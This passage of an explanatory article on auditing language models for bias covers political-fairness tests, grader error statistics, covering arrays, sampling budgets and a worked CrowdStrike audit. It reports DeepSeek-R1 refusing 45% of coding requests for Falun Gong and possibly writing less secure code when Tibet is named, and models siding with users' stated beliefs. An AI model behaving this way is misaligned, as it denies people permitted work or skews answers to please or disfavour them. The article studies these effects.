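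OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often political answers are biased. If, hypothetically, one answer in a thousand were political, nearly 10% of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

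### Companies that grade their own products

Each company wrote its own definition of fairness, chose the topics, supplied the grader and tested its own models. Anthropic also trains Claude towards the same goal, by rewarding answers that fit traits such as discussing politics without taking sides. Its test therefore measures how well that training worked by Anthropic's own definition, and a high score is not independent evidence that the model is fair.

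Anthropic published its full set of prompts and its instructions to the grader under an open licence, so outsiders can rerun the test, substitute another grader, remove pairs they consider unequal or add topics. OpenAI's post gives ten example questions and simplified grading instructions, which is not enough to repeat its evaluation. Nobody outside the company can check its estimate for real traffic.

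Anthropic's published test is limited to American politics and single answers to short requests, and it gives every topic equal weight whether or not voters care about it. Rerunning the prompts with the same instructions also reuses Anthropic's definition of bias. Published prompts can end up in a later model's training data, so that model's score may rise partly because it was trained on the questions. Anthropic has asked three outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression more broadly.

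Outsiders also have no settled definition of political neutrality to apply instead. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate opinion is a position too. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* adds that a model which sticks to the facts can look biased when the facts on a contested issue favour one side. Anthropic's grader counts the strength of evidence when it compares two arguments, so if only one side has good evidence, a model would have to pad the weaker essay or hold back on the stronger one to produce an equal pair.

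### Answers that a rule can grade

An auditor can avoid much of this judgement by asking for an answer that a fixed rule can score. The rule might look for a yes or no, or it might be a program that scans generated code for known flaws. A rule takes little work to apply and always gives the same text the same score.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, used yes-or-no answers to test how far a model follows the person asking. They wrote 20 statements of belief, one for and one against on each of ten topics, including abortion, climate change, the Second World War and the angles of a triangle. Each statement appeared with two verbs ("I believe" and "I think") and in four conditions, making 160 prompts. In two conditions, the user asked for evidence that either supported or challenged the stated belief, and then for a yes or no. In the other two, the user stated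 the belief and asked whether it, or its opposite, was true. The researchers sent each prompt ten times to six models, three of which ran at two reasoning settings, giving nine configurations and 14,400 answers.

The design is symmetrical, so a model that ignores the user should score 50%. For example, a model that always answers that gravity makes objects fall will agree with a user who believes this and contradict a user who denies it, so it sides with the user half the time. When explicitly instructed to support or challenge a claim, the models followed the user in 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 84% (Gemini 3 Pro) of answers. When the user only stated a belief, the range was 47% to 57%, close to the score of a model that ignores the user. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

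Adas and colleagues describe the effect of the explicit instruction as manipulation. That term seems too strong for abortion, because a user who asks for the case against his own view and gets a "no" has arguably received what he asked for. A model that changes its answer about gravity is harder to excuse. The published significance levels overstate the evidence, since the tests count ten repeats of one prompt as ten independent observations. The gap between explicit instructions and stated beliefs is still convincing because it appears in every model.

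The rule is applied only to the yes or no in each answer. When asked to challenge the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, some models answered no and then explained that the sum differs on curved surfaces. That explanation is correct, but the rule puts the answer in the same category as a plain falsehood.

A grading rule can also be exact when the question is artificial. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by the research studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. Grading required only the candidate's party. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. Convovo used the developer interface, and OpenAI objected that the ordinary ChatGPT app declines to tell people how to vote, as it did in Convovo's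 first test. The percentages describe forced choices, as do the one-word country rankings that Kerche and colleagues collected.

### People and models as graders

People can grade free text, but they are slow and don't always agree with each other. In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions, requested 30-word answers, and had a reporter mark whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The test had more than two dozen questions, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a Hungarian account of it, so one answer can change a percentage by three or four points.

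These results are compatible with Anthropic's high scores for Claude. The Post measured which side a model argues when the user does not choose one, while Anthropic measured whether a model argues equally well for whichever side the user chooses. A model could write excellent essays for both parties on request and still lean left on open questions. An auditor needs both tests to claim that a model is politically fair.

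The same grades can support different summaries, depending on whether balance is measured across all answers or within each one. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* names Grok as one of the two most balanced models in the Post's test. Grok's answers were 40% left only, 33% right only and 27% both, so its one-sided answers nearly cancelled out, but most answers gave only one side. Gemini presented both sides in almost every answer.

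Researchers in Sweden used political parties as the reference point. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how they gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish issues and collected just over 148,000 texts. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared it with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Most models were near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. Party positions give the grader a concrete reference, though the political middle in Sweden differs from that in other countries.

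No person could read 148,000 essays, so large audits mostly rely on a second model to grade the answers. The best audits don't tell the grader what was varied. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) took this approach in a study of 160 ChatGPT users shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections. Each user's own account sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. CITP then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without telling them whether memory was on.

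Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations when memory was on. The researchers could separate this small effect from chance only because they had two answers under each setting, which showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary by themselves. An audit through the developer interface, without a real user's history, would have missed the effect.

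The graders found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. A week after the election, the team repeated the study with the questions in the past tense. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and that most of the named candidates were Democrats. Either the new wording or the end of the campaign could explain the rise.

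### When two graders disagree

A model used as a grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades, especially if the same company made both. To check for this, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade each tested model's answers to 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 94% for two Claude models and 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

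High agreement is easy to reach when most pairs are fair. If each grader called 90% of pairs even-handed, and did so at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the graders cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

That is close to the 0.55 that Anthropic reports for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which it describes as moderate agreement. For the measure of opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to bring its grades closer to GPT-5's, which makes agreement on that measure less impressive.

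The graders differed most over Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to two kinds of pair that GPT-5 sometimes passed and Claude failed. In the first, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked, for instance by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. In the second, both answers were helpful, but one was clearly better argued. Claude's grading seems closer to the written criteria, which mention evidence and persuasiveness, but Llama's 66% still depends partly on how strictly the grader applies them. The check offers some reassurance about favouritism, because the largest gap was over a model that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made.

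### How grader errors change a comparison

Suppose that a grader looks for thin answers, meaning answers that give the user clearly less than the request called for. Let $p$ be the true share of thin answers. The grader's sensitivity is the share of thin answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Thin answers make up $p$ of the total, and the grader correctly flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Good answers make up $1-p$, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

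$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

If the grader makes the same errors on both political sides, the false alarms partly cancel when the auditor subtracts one side from the other:

$$\text{observed gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

The term in brackets is below 1 for any imperfect grader, so equal error rates make a true difference look smaller. Unequal error rates can distort the comparison more, as these invented cases show. Sensitivity is 90% in all of them.

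| Case | True thin answers (left / right) | Specificity (left / right) | Observed thin answers (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 30% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 34% / 18% |
| Unequal errors, no true gap | 20% / 20% | 95% / 85% | 22% / 30% |
| Unequal errors, true gap | 20% / 12% | 95% / 85% | 22% / 24% |

In the first case, the audit measures a 20-point gap as 16 points. In the second, the grader finds fault with good answers to right-leaning requests more often, so the audit reports an 8-point gap where none exists. In the third, the left-leaning requests are treated worse, but the audit reports the reverse. Sending more prompts does not correct these errors, because the grader repeats them on each new batch, and a larger sample makes a false gap look more certain.

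The formula also makes near-perfect scores hard to interpret. A model that treated every pair evenly would score 98.3% if the grader wrongly failed 1.7% of fair pairs. In Anthropic's check, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 8% of pairs, several times the gap between the latest Claude scores and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% could therefore come from a change in the grader as easily as from a change in the model.

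To find out whether a grader's errors differ between left-leaning and right-leaning answers, an auditor needs to compare its grades with human judgments of the same answers, counting each side separately. The human raters should hold a range of political views, because raters who all lean one way may share the grader's errors. An overall agreement rate such as 92% can hide a difference between the sides, since the disagreements might all fall on one of them. The auditor can also delete the evidence from some essays on each side and check whether the grader detects the omission equally often.

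With both error rates in hand, the auditor can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the second case in the table, this gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20% for the left and (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75 = 20% for the right, and the false gap disappears. The correction requires accurate estimates of the error rates. If people label 100 good answers on each side, the two specificities have standard errors of about 2 and 4 points, so the auditor could detect the 10-point difference between them but would probably miss a 3-point difference.

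## Choosing which combinations to run, and what they cost

An auditor who varies only the name on job applications can miss a bias that appears only when the applicant is also older. Varying several features at once can reveal it, but the number of prompts grows quickly. If the auditor crosses every level of every factor, the number of calls to the model is

$$\text{calls} = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_k \times \text{tasks} \times \text{repeats}$$

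where $L_1$ to $L_k$ are the numbers of levels of the $k$ factors. Four factors with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 variants. With 50 applications as tasks and five repeats, that makes 20,250 calls, and a fifth three-level factor raises the total to 60,750. The same multiplication took Kerche and colleagues' audit of places to 20.3 million queries.

### Nine variants instead of 81

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. They usually use a covering array, which is a shorter list of variants. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. In an array of strength $t$, each combination of levels for any $t$ factors appears in at least one row. Most testers choose a strength of two, which covers every combination of levels for any two factors.

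This array of strength two covers a hiring audit with four three-level factors:

| Variant | Name | Age | Career gap | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emily Walsh | 28 | none | city |
| 2 | Emily Walsh | 45 | one year | suburb |
| 3 | Emily Walsh | 62 | three years | village |
| 4 | Lakisha Washington | 28 | one year | village |
| 5 | Lakisha Washington | 45 | three years | city |
| 6 | Lakisha Washington | 62 | none | suburb |
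| 7 | no name | 28 | three years | suburb |
| 8 | no name | 45 | none | village |
| 9 | no name | 62 | one year | city |

In any two columns, each of the nine combinations appears exactly once. No shorter list could work, because two three-level factors have nine combinations. An auditor can build the array by numbering the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2 and listing all nine combinations in the first two columns. The third column is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first plus the second, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 3. For factors with unequal numbers of levels, auditors can use existing programs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several, including ACTS and PICT.

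Some combinations make no sense, such as a 22-year-old applicant with 20 years of experience. The auditor has to exclude these before building the array, because deleting a row afterwards also deletes the sensible pairs in it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a word processor with 72 combinations of font settings. An array of nine tests covers every pair, but three of the nine make the same character both superscript and subscript.

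### What the shorter list can miss

If a single level or a pair of levels is enough to cause a bad answer, at least one of the nine variants contains that cause. Running that variant once would reveal the fault in an ordinary program, but with a language model it may take several runs.

The array gives no such guarantee for three factors together. Four three-level factors have 108 three-way combinations, and the nine variants contain only 36. A model that rejected Lakisha Washington only when she was 62 and had a three-year career gap would pass the audit, because no variant combines those three levels. An array of strength three would include that combination, but it needs 27 variants.

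Testers accept this risk because, according to studies that Wu and colleagues cite, most software failures are caused by one or two factors, and few involve more than six. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) adds that arrays of strength four to six can sometimes come close to testing everything. These findings come from conventional software, where a fault is often in a line of code that runs only under one or two conditions. Language models may not follow the same pattern, because they have no such lines.

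A covering array also breaks up matched pairs, which is a more serious problem for a fairness audit. Any two rows in the table differ in three of the four factors, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the name. Comparing the average for each name can mislead too. Suppose the model invites 30% of applicants who have a three-year gap and live in a village, and 60% of all others, whatever their name. Only Emily has that combination, in variant 3. Her average falls to 50% while Lakisha's stays at 60%, so the name appears to have a 10-point effect when it has none.

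An auditor can avoid this by using the array only for the background factors. The last three columns still cover every pair of values across age, career gap and home, so the auditor sends each row under all three names. This takes 27 variants and makes every row a matched comparison. The 27 variants also cover every three-way combination that includes the name, so they would catch the model that rejects Lakisha at 62 after a long gap.

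### Do biases depend on combinations?

In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) looked for biases that appear only when two attributes change together. They replaced words about race, gender or body in film reviews and legal documents, and checked whether a model's label changed. GPT-3.5 kept its negative label for one review when they changed only "British" to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women", but labelled it positive when they changed both.

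Across 18 models, making two replacements in a text changed its label 14.61% of the time. In 16.62% of those cases, neither replacement had changed the label by itself, so testing one attribute at a time would have given no warning in about one case out of six.

The overall rate depends heavily on the task. GPT-3.5 changed its answer in 7% of the altered film reviews and 91% of the altered European Union laws. A film review has two possible labels, while a law can have any combination of 100 labels, and Souani and colleagues counted any change in that combination as bias. Some replacements also altered the meaning of the text, such as when a "funny and cute" film became "funny and manly". An auditor who repeats this test should also make two harmless replacements in each text, such as swapping one weekday for another, to see how often the answer changes anyway.

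Souani and colleagues stopped at two attributes because testing more would have taken too much computation. *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Bin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used covering arrays to test combinations of more than two attributes in models that take images as well as text. The array selects combinations of personal attributes, and an image generator then makes pictures of people who fit them. The researchers report compounding biases that tests of one or two attributes do not reveal.

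Earlier work on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, suggests the same. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) reports a bias score of 0.693 for race, gender and physical characteristics together, compared with 0.567 to 0.59 for pairs of these attributes in the same images. However, the score is the largest deviation in any group. Dividing the same pictures into more, smaller groups tends to raise that maximum by chance, so part of the increase may not be bias.

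### How much a reduced list finds

To find out what a short list misses, researchers have to run the full list as well. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues did this for the order of options in multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025). Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers chose six that together put any three options in every order relative to each other. They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and counted a question as unstable if the answer under any of the six orders differed from the answer to the original question. The share of unstable questions ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra.

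On four of the subjects, the researchers also ran the other 23 orders. With the six-order list, they found 78% to 100% of the unstable questions that they found with the full list. For business ethics, they found 63 of the 70.

Chance probably affected both counts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered the same question differently even when the order was the same, and they suggest that future arrays include each combination more than once. If an answer differed from the original by chance 3% of the time, testing six extra orders would flag about 17% of the questions whose answers don't depend on order, and testing 23 would flag about 50%. Without repeats, nobody can tell how many of the seven extra business ethics questions depended on order.

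Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, ran a larger comparison with better checks. They asked four small open models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded each photograph in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four levels of severity. This gave 20 altered photographs and 20 altered questions, or 400 combinations, for each original pair. They ran every combination, so they could see what any shorter list would have missed.

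Many questions that passed all 40 single-alteration tests failed when alterations were combined. For the two Qwen models, 26% and 29% of such questions failed at least one of the 400 combinations, even though fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. The failures clustered in particular questions, so the low average error rate didn't show how many questions were affected.

Wan and Wang then tested a common shortcut, running only the 25 combinations with both alterations at their most severe. Of the questions that also passed all of these, 11% and 14% failed somewhere else in the full list. Chance explains little of this gap between the shortcut and the full list, because when they sent the failed prompts again, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable prompts that had passed the first time failed the second time.

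Covering arrays did better than random selection but worse than methods that prioritized severe combinations or past failures. With 25 extra queries for each question, the arrays found 53% and 57% of the affected questions in the two Qwen models. Random selection found about 43%, and starting with the most severe combinations found 65% and 68%. The best method, which started with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models, found about 80%. The arrays spread queries evenly over pairs of levels, but the failures were concentrated in particular combinations.

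An auditor of text models should treat these percentages with caution, because Wan and Wang studied blurred photographs and misspelt questions on models of at most 8 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods is still useful. A covering array is a reasonable place to start when the auditor knows nothing about where failures occur. After a few audits, records of earlier failures are probably a better guide.

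### More tasks or more repeats?

An auditor with a fixed number of calls also has to divide them between tasks and repeats. With $n$ tasks and $r$ repeats of each, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n r}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, which is large if the model almost always approves some applications and almost never approves others. The variance within tasks, $\sigma_w^2$, comes from chance differences among answers to the same prompt. Repeats reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

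Suppose that the variance is 0.10 between tasks and 0.06 within them, and the auditor can afford 250 calls. With 50 tasks and five repeats, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{50} + \frac{0.06}{250}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. With 250 tasks sent once each, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{250} + \frac{0.06}{250}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. Even 1,000 repeats of the same 50 tasks would leave it at about 4.5 points.

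The advantage is smaller when the auditor measures the gap between two names, because pairing already removes most differences between tasks. If the gap has a variance of 0.01 between tasks and 0.12 between repeats of the same task, the standard error for 250 pairs is 2.6 points with 50 tasks run five times each, and 2.3 points with 250 tasks run once each.

Repeats are still necessary for some purposes. An auditor who sends each prompt once can't tell a model that accepts each application half the time from one that always accepts half of the applications and always rejects the rest. Any claim about a single application also needs repeats. A sensible compromise is a pilot with perhaps 20 tasks and five repeats of each, which gives rough estimates of the variance between tasks and between repeats. Neither sending each prompt once nor repeating it helps much with behaviour so rare that it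 may not occur once in the whole audit.

The best number of repeats also depends on what a new task costs. If a task costs $c_t$ to write and check and each call costs $c_c$, the most efficient number is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_t}{c_c}}$$

With the variances in the first example, about eight repeats per task are justified if creating a task costs 100 times as much as a call. If a program generates tasks for about the price of a call, the formula gives less than one repeat, so the auditor should send each task once and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks.

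### Filling in the calls nobody made

A statistical model can also estimate some results without making the calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called PromptEval for a related problem. A model's score on a test depends on how the tester words the instructions, so PromptEval aims to estimate the scores for 100 different wordings, or templates, without running every question under each one.

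The combinations of templates and questions form a grid, with a row for each template and a column for each question. Each cell contains 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and a template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval estimates all the scores in four steps.

1. It chooses a small share of the cells to run. At each turn it takes one of the least-used templates and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so the calls spread evenly over the grid.
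2. It fits a model in which every template $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$ and every question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

3. It fills each empty cell with this probability and averages the row, using the real results where they exist.
4. It sorts the 100 estimated scores and reads off the median, the lowest 5% or any other point in the distribution.

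Educational testers use the same formula to compare pupils who answered different questions. A template with strength 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The formula adjusts for a template happening to get hard questions by using the other templates' results to estimate how hard those questions are.

Sharing information this way is essential with so few calls. If 200 calls cover 100 templates, each template gets two questions, so its own average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The better versions of PromptEval also use features of the templates, such as their meaning or punctuation, so that results from one template help estimate the results for similar ones.

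Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on complete grids from three collections of tests, including MMLU with 15 open models. They report that 200 calls per subject, on average 0.88% of the full MMLU grid, were enough to estimate the median accurately. Estimating scores for the best and worst templates took more calls. They put the number of calls needed for accurate estimates across the distribution at two to four times the number needed to run a single template. PromptEval was clearly more accurate than plain averages from the same number of calls, but its advantage shrank when they kept only a fifth of the templates.

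An auditor could use the same method to check the grader. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a grading model 100 differently worded instructions and estimated the resulting scores from about 2% of the possible calls. The ranking of the four models being tested changed under 36% of the wordings.

PromptEval is less suitable for finding bias that affects only some tasks, because its formula treats a template that helps on one question as helping on all of them. If a name hurts applicants for engineering jobs but not for nursing jobs, the formula spreads the effect over both. An auditor can add a separate term for each kind of job, but must first suspect a difference. For the main comparison between names, I would run the real calls and use PromptEval to check whether the result holds across many wordings.

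### What 10,000 calls cost

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, usually at different prices:

$$\text{cost} = \text{calls} \times (\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price}) + \text{grading}$$

According to its price list, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for input that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has already stored. That is 0.05 times the price of ordinary input, which therefore costs $2 per million. The same calculation gives $4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. The example below assumes that output costs five times as much as input, as it did for models such as Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's 2025 list.

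Suppose each prompt has 600 tokens and each answer 300. For 10,000 calls, the model reads 6 million tokens and writes 3 million. With Sonnet 5.5, that costs 6 × $2 + 3 × $10 = $42. If Sonnet 5.5 also grades every answer, it reads the prompt, the answer and perhaps 500 tokens of instructions each time, and writes a verdict of about 20 tokens. Grading then costs 14 × $2 + 0.2 × $10 = $30.

| Model under test | Input / output price per million tokens | Answers | Answers and grading |
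|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $42 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $84 | $114 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $168 | $198 |

Anthropic offers a 50% discount on these totals to customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the answers. Reasoning raises the cost, since providers generally bill reasoning tokens as output. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the bill would rise by $200.

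At these prices, the full hiring audit of 20,250 calls would cost about $146 on Sonnet 5.5, and the 27-variant design, with 6,750 calls, about $49. Saving $97 hardly justifies the risk of missing a combination, so an auditor with short prompts, few factors and one model to test should usually run everything. Shorter lists become worthwhile with ten factors, long answers or 20 models. Speed can also be a reason to use a shorter list. Chandrasekaran and colleagues could not finish the full list for four of their eight subjects because OpenAI limited the number of requests per day.

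### Costs outside the bill

People's time often costs more than the calls. To estimate a grader's error rates, two people might each label 200 answers, spending three minutes on each answer. That takes 20 hours and costs $600 at an assumed $30 an hour, several times the price of the full hiring audit. For a political audit, recruiting a balanced group of raters may take even longer.

Realistic tasks also take a lot of time and computation, even when a program writes the variants. Souani and colleagues generated 132 million altered texts and discarded 97.58% of them because the grammar no longer matched the original. Generating the longer texts took 21 days on a large server. Reading a sample of the remaining texts takes more time. Wan and Wang had two people read 300 altered questions to check that the meaning hadn't changed, and all 300 passed.

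Whenever the provider updates the model, the auditor can rerun the same prompts but has to pay for a new sample of human labels to measure the grader's error rates again. The new model may write longer answers, hedge differently or refuse in new words, so the old error rates may no longer apply.

Saved results can reduce the number of calls a later audit needs. Wan and Wang estimate that testing a new model on about 300 questions takes 10,000 to 13,000 calls if records from earlier models are used to guide the search. Building those records takes 327,000 to 420,000 calls on other models, or 62,000 to 154,000 on the model itself. An auditor who expects to repeat the work should run the full list once, while the model is available, and keep every prompt, answer and grade.

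## A full audit worked through: political words and insecure code

People who ask a language model for code often say who it is for. That detail shouldn't affect the code's security, and the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether it does. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet.

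### From 50 tasks to 30,250 calls

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. They varied only the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and continued with up to two phrases. One phrase described a customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company", and the other a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan". They tested 121 combinations of these phrases and sent every task five times with each combination, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 calls to each model.

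CrowdStrike lists the phrases but does not explain how they produce 121 settings. The list contains 13 named organisations (including CrowdStrike), 12 generic customers, and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two categories. The researchers may have combined every generic customer with every place or group and used each named organisation once by itself, which gives 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 settings. In that case, every generic customer appears both with and without Tibet, providing the matched pairs that a fair comparison needs.

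The team ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from its public weights because DeepSeek's app and developer interface might add filters. It compared the results with those from two unnamed Western open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and from a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

A second language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One person graded 85 randomly chosen answers by the same criteria, and the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, or about eight mistakes. The sample had fewer than one answer per setting, so it can't show whether the model made more mistakes in some settings than in others. Such a difference could create a false gap, as in the political audits. CrowdStrike does not say whether the grading model saw the system prompt. If it did, the word "Tibet" could have affected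 the grade as well as the code.

The grader's F1 score was 0.89. This measure combines the share of flagged answers that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable answers that the grader flagged. If the score has its usual definition, the two figures together imply that more than a third of the 85 answers were vulnerable. That share is far above DeepSeek-R1's baseline, so the sample may have included answers from weaker models.

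### What the audit found

With neither phrase in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Uren's (2025) *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* gives a rate of 16% for one Western model. These rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as a vulnerability. The security company Veracode tested 18 models and found flaws in 38% of the code, even though some of the models were much newer than R1, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

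When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate of insecure code rose to 27.2%. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always wrote the code.

CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50%. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 8.2/19 = 43% in relative terms, and it applies to one setting out of 121. VentureBeat presents it as a general effect in its headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. Uren suspects cherry-picking, because CrowdStrike gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or any other Tibetan customer. CrowdStrike also omits the Western models' rates with political phrases, so readers cannot tell whether mentioning Tibet makes those models' code worse too.

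### How much of the gap comes from Tibet?

CrowdStrike published no standard errors. The calculations below, and those on refusals, are the author's own and use the published percentages.

The Tibet prompt adds both an industrial control system and a place to the baseline. The Washington Post reported some of the results in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems, apparently with no place named. Naming Tibet adds only 4.4 points to that rate. The other 3.8 points of the increase over the baseline come from the control system, which has nothing to do with Chinese politics.

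Each setting has 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If all of them were independent, the standard error of the 8.2-point gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. Luck would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The matched gap of 4.4 points has a standard error of 3.9 points, and luck would produce it about one time in four. The best-known figure in the audit is therefore weak evidence about Tibet when taken by itself.

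The answers are not independent, however, because the model answers each task five times, and a model that writes insecure code for a task once will probably do so again. The 8.2-point gap amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable answers out of 250, so four tasks that went from five secure answers to five insecure ones would account for it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats of a task, the standard error of a single rate grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 4\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error of the 27.2% rate rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points.

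Using the same 50 tasks in both settings has the opposite effect, as in any matched comparison. An auditor can account for both effects by calculating the gap for each task and using the spread of those 50 gaps to estimate the standard error. A standard deviation of 20 points would give a standard error of $20/\sqrt{50} \approx 2.8$ points, which would make an 8.2-point gap fairly convincing. A standard deviation of 40 points would give a standard error of 5.7 points, which would not. CrowdStrike does not give results for individual tasks, so readers cannot do this calculation.

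### Testing 120 settings against one baseline

Suppose an auditor compares 120 settings with a baseline and accepts any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. If no phrase has any effect, the auditor should still expect 120 × 0.05 = 6 false alarms, about three of them increases. False alarms also tend to occur together because every comparison uses the same baseline. The baseline has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so if it came out too low by chance, many settings would look worse at once.

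The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.04%, so a setting would need a gap of roughly 13 or 14 points to pass. The correction protects against even one false alarm, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the reported findings. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values (a p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed) from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

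$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The first $k$ results then count as findings. With 120 comparisons, the threshold is 0.04% for the smallest p-value, 0.08% for the second smallest, and so on. The Tibet setting, at about 3%, would pass only if around 70 settings had p-values that low. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or any correction.

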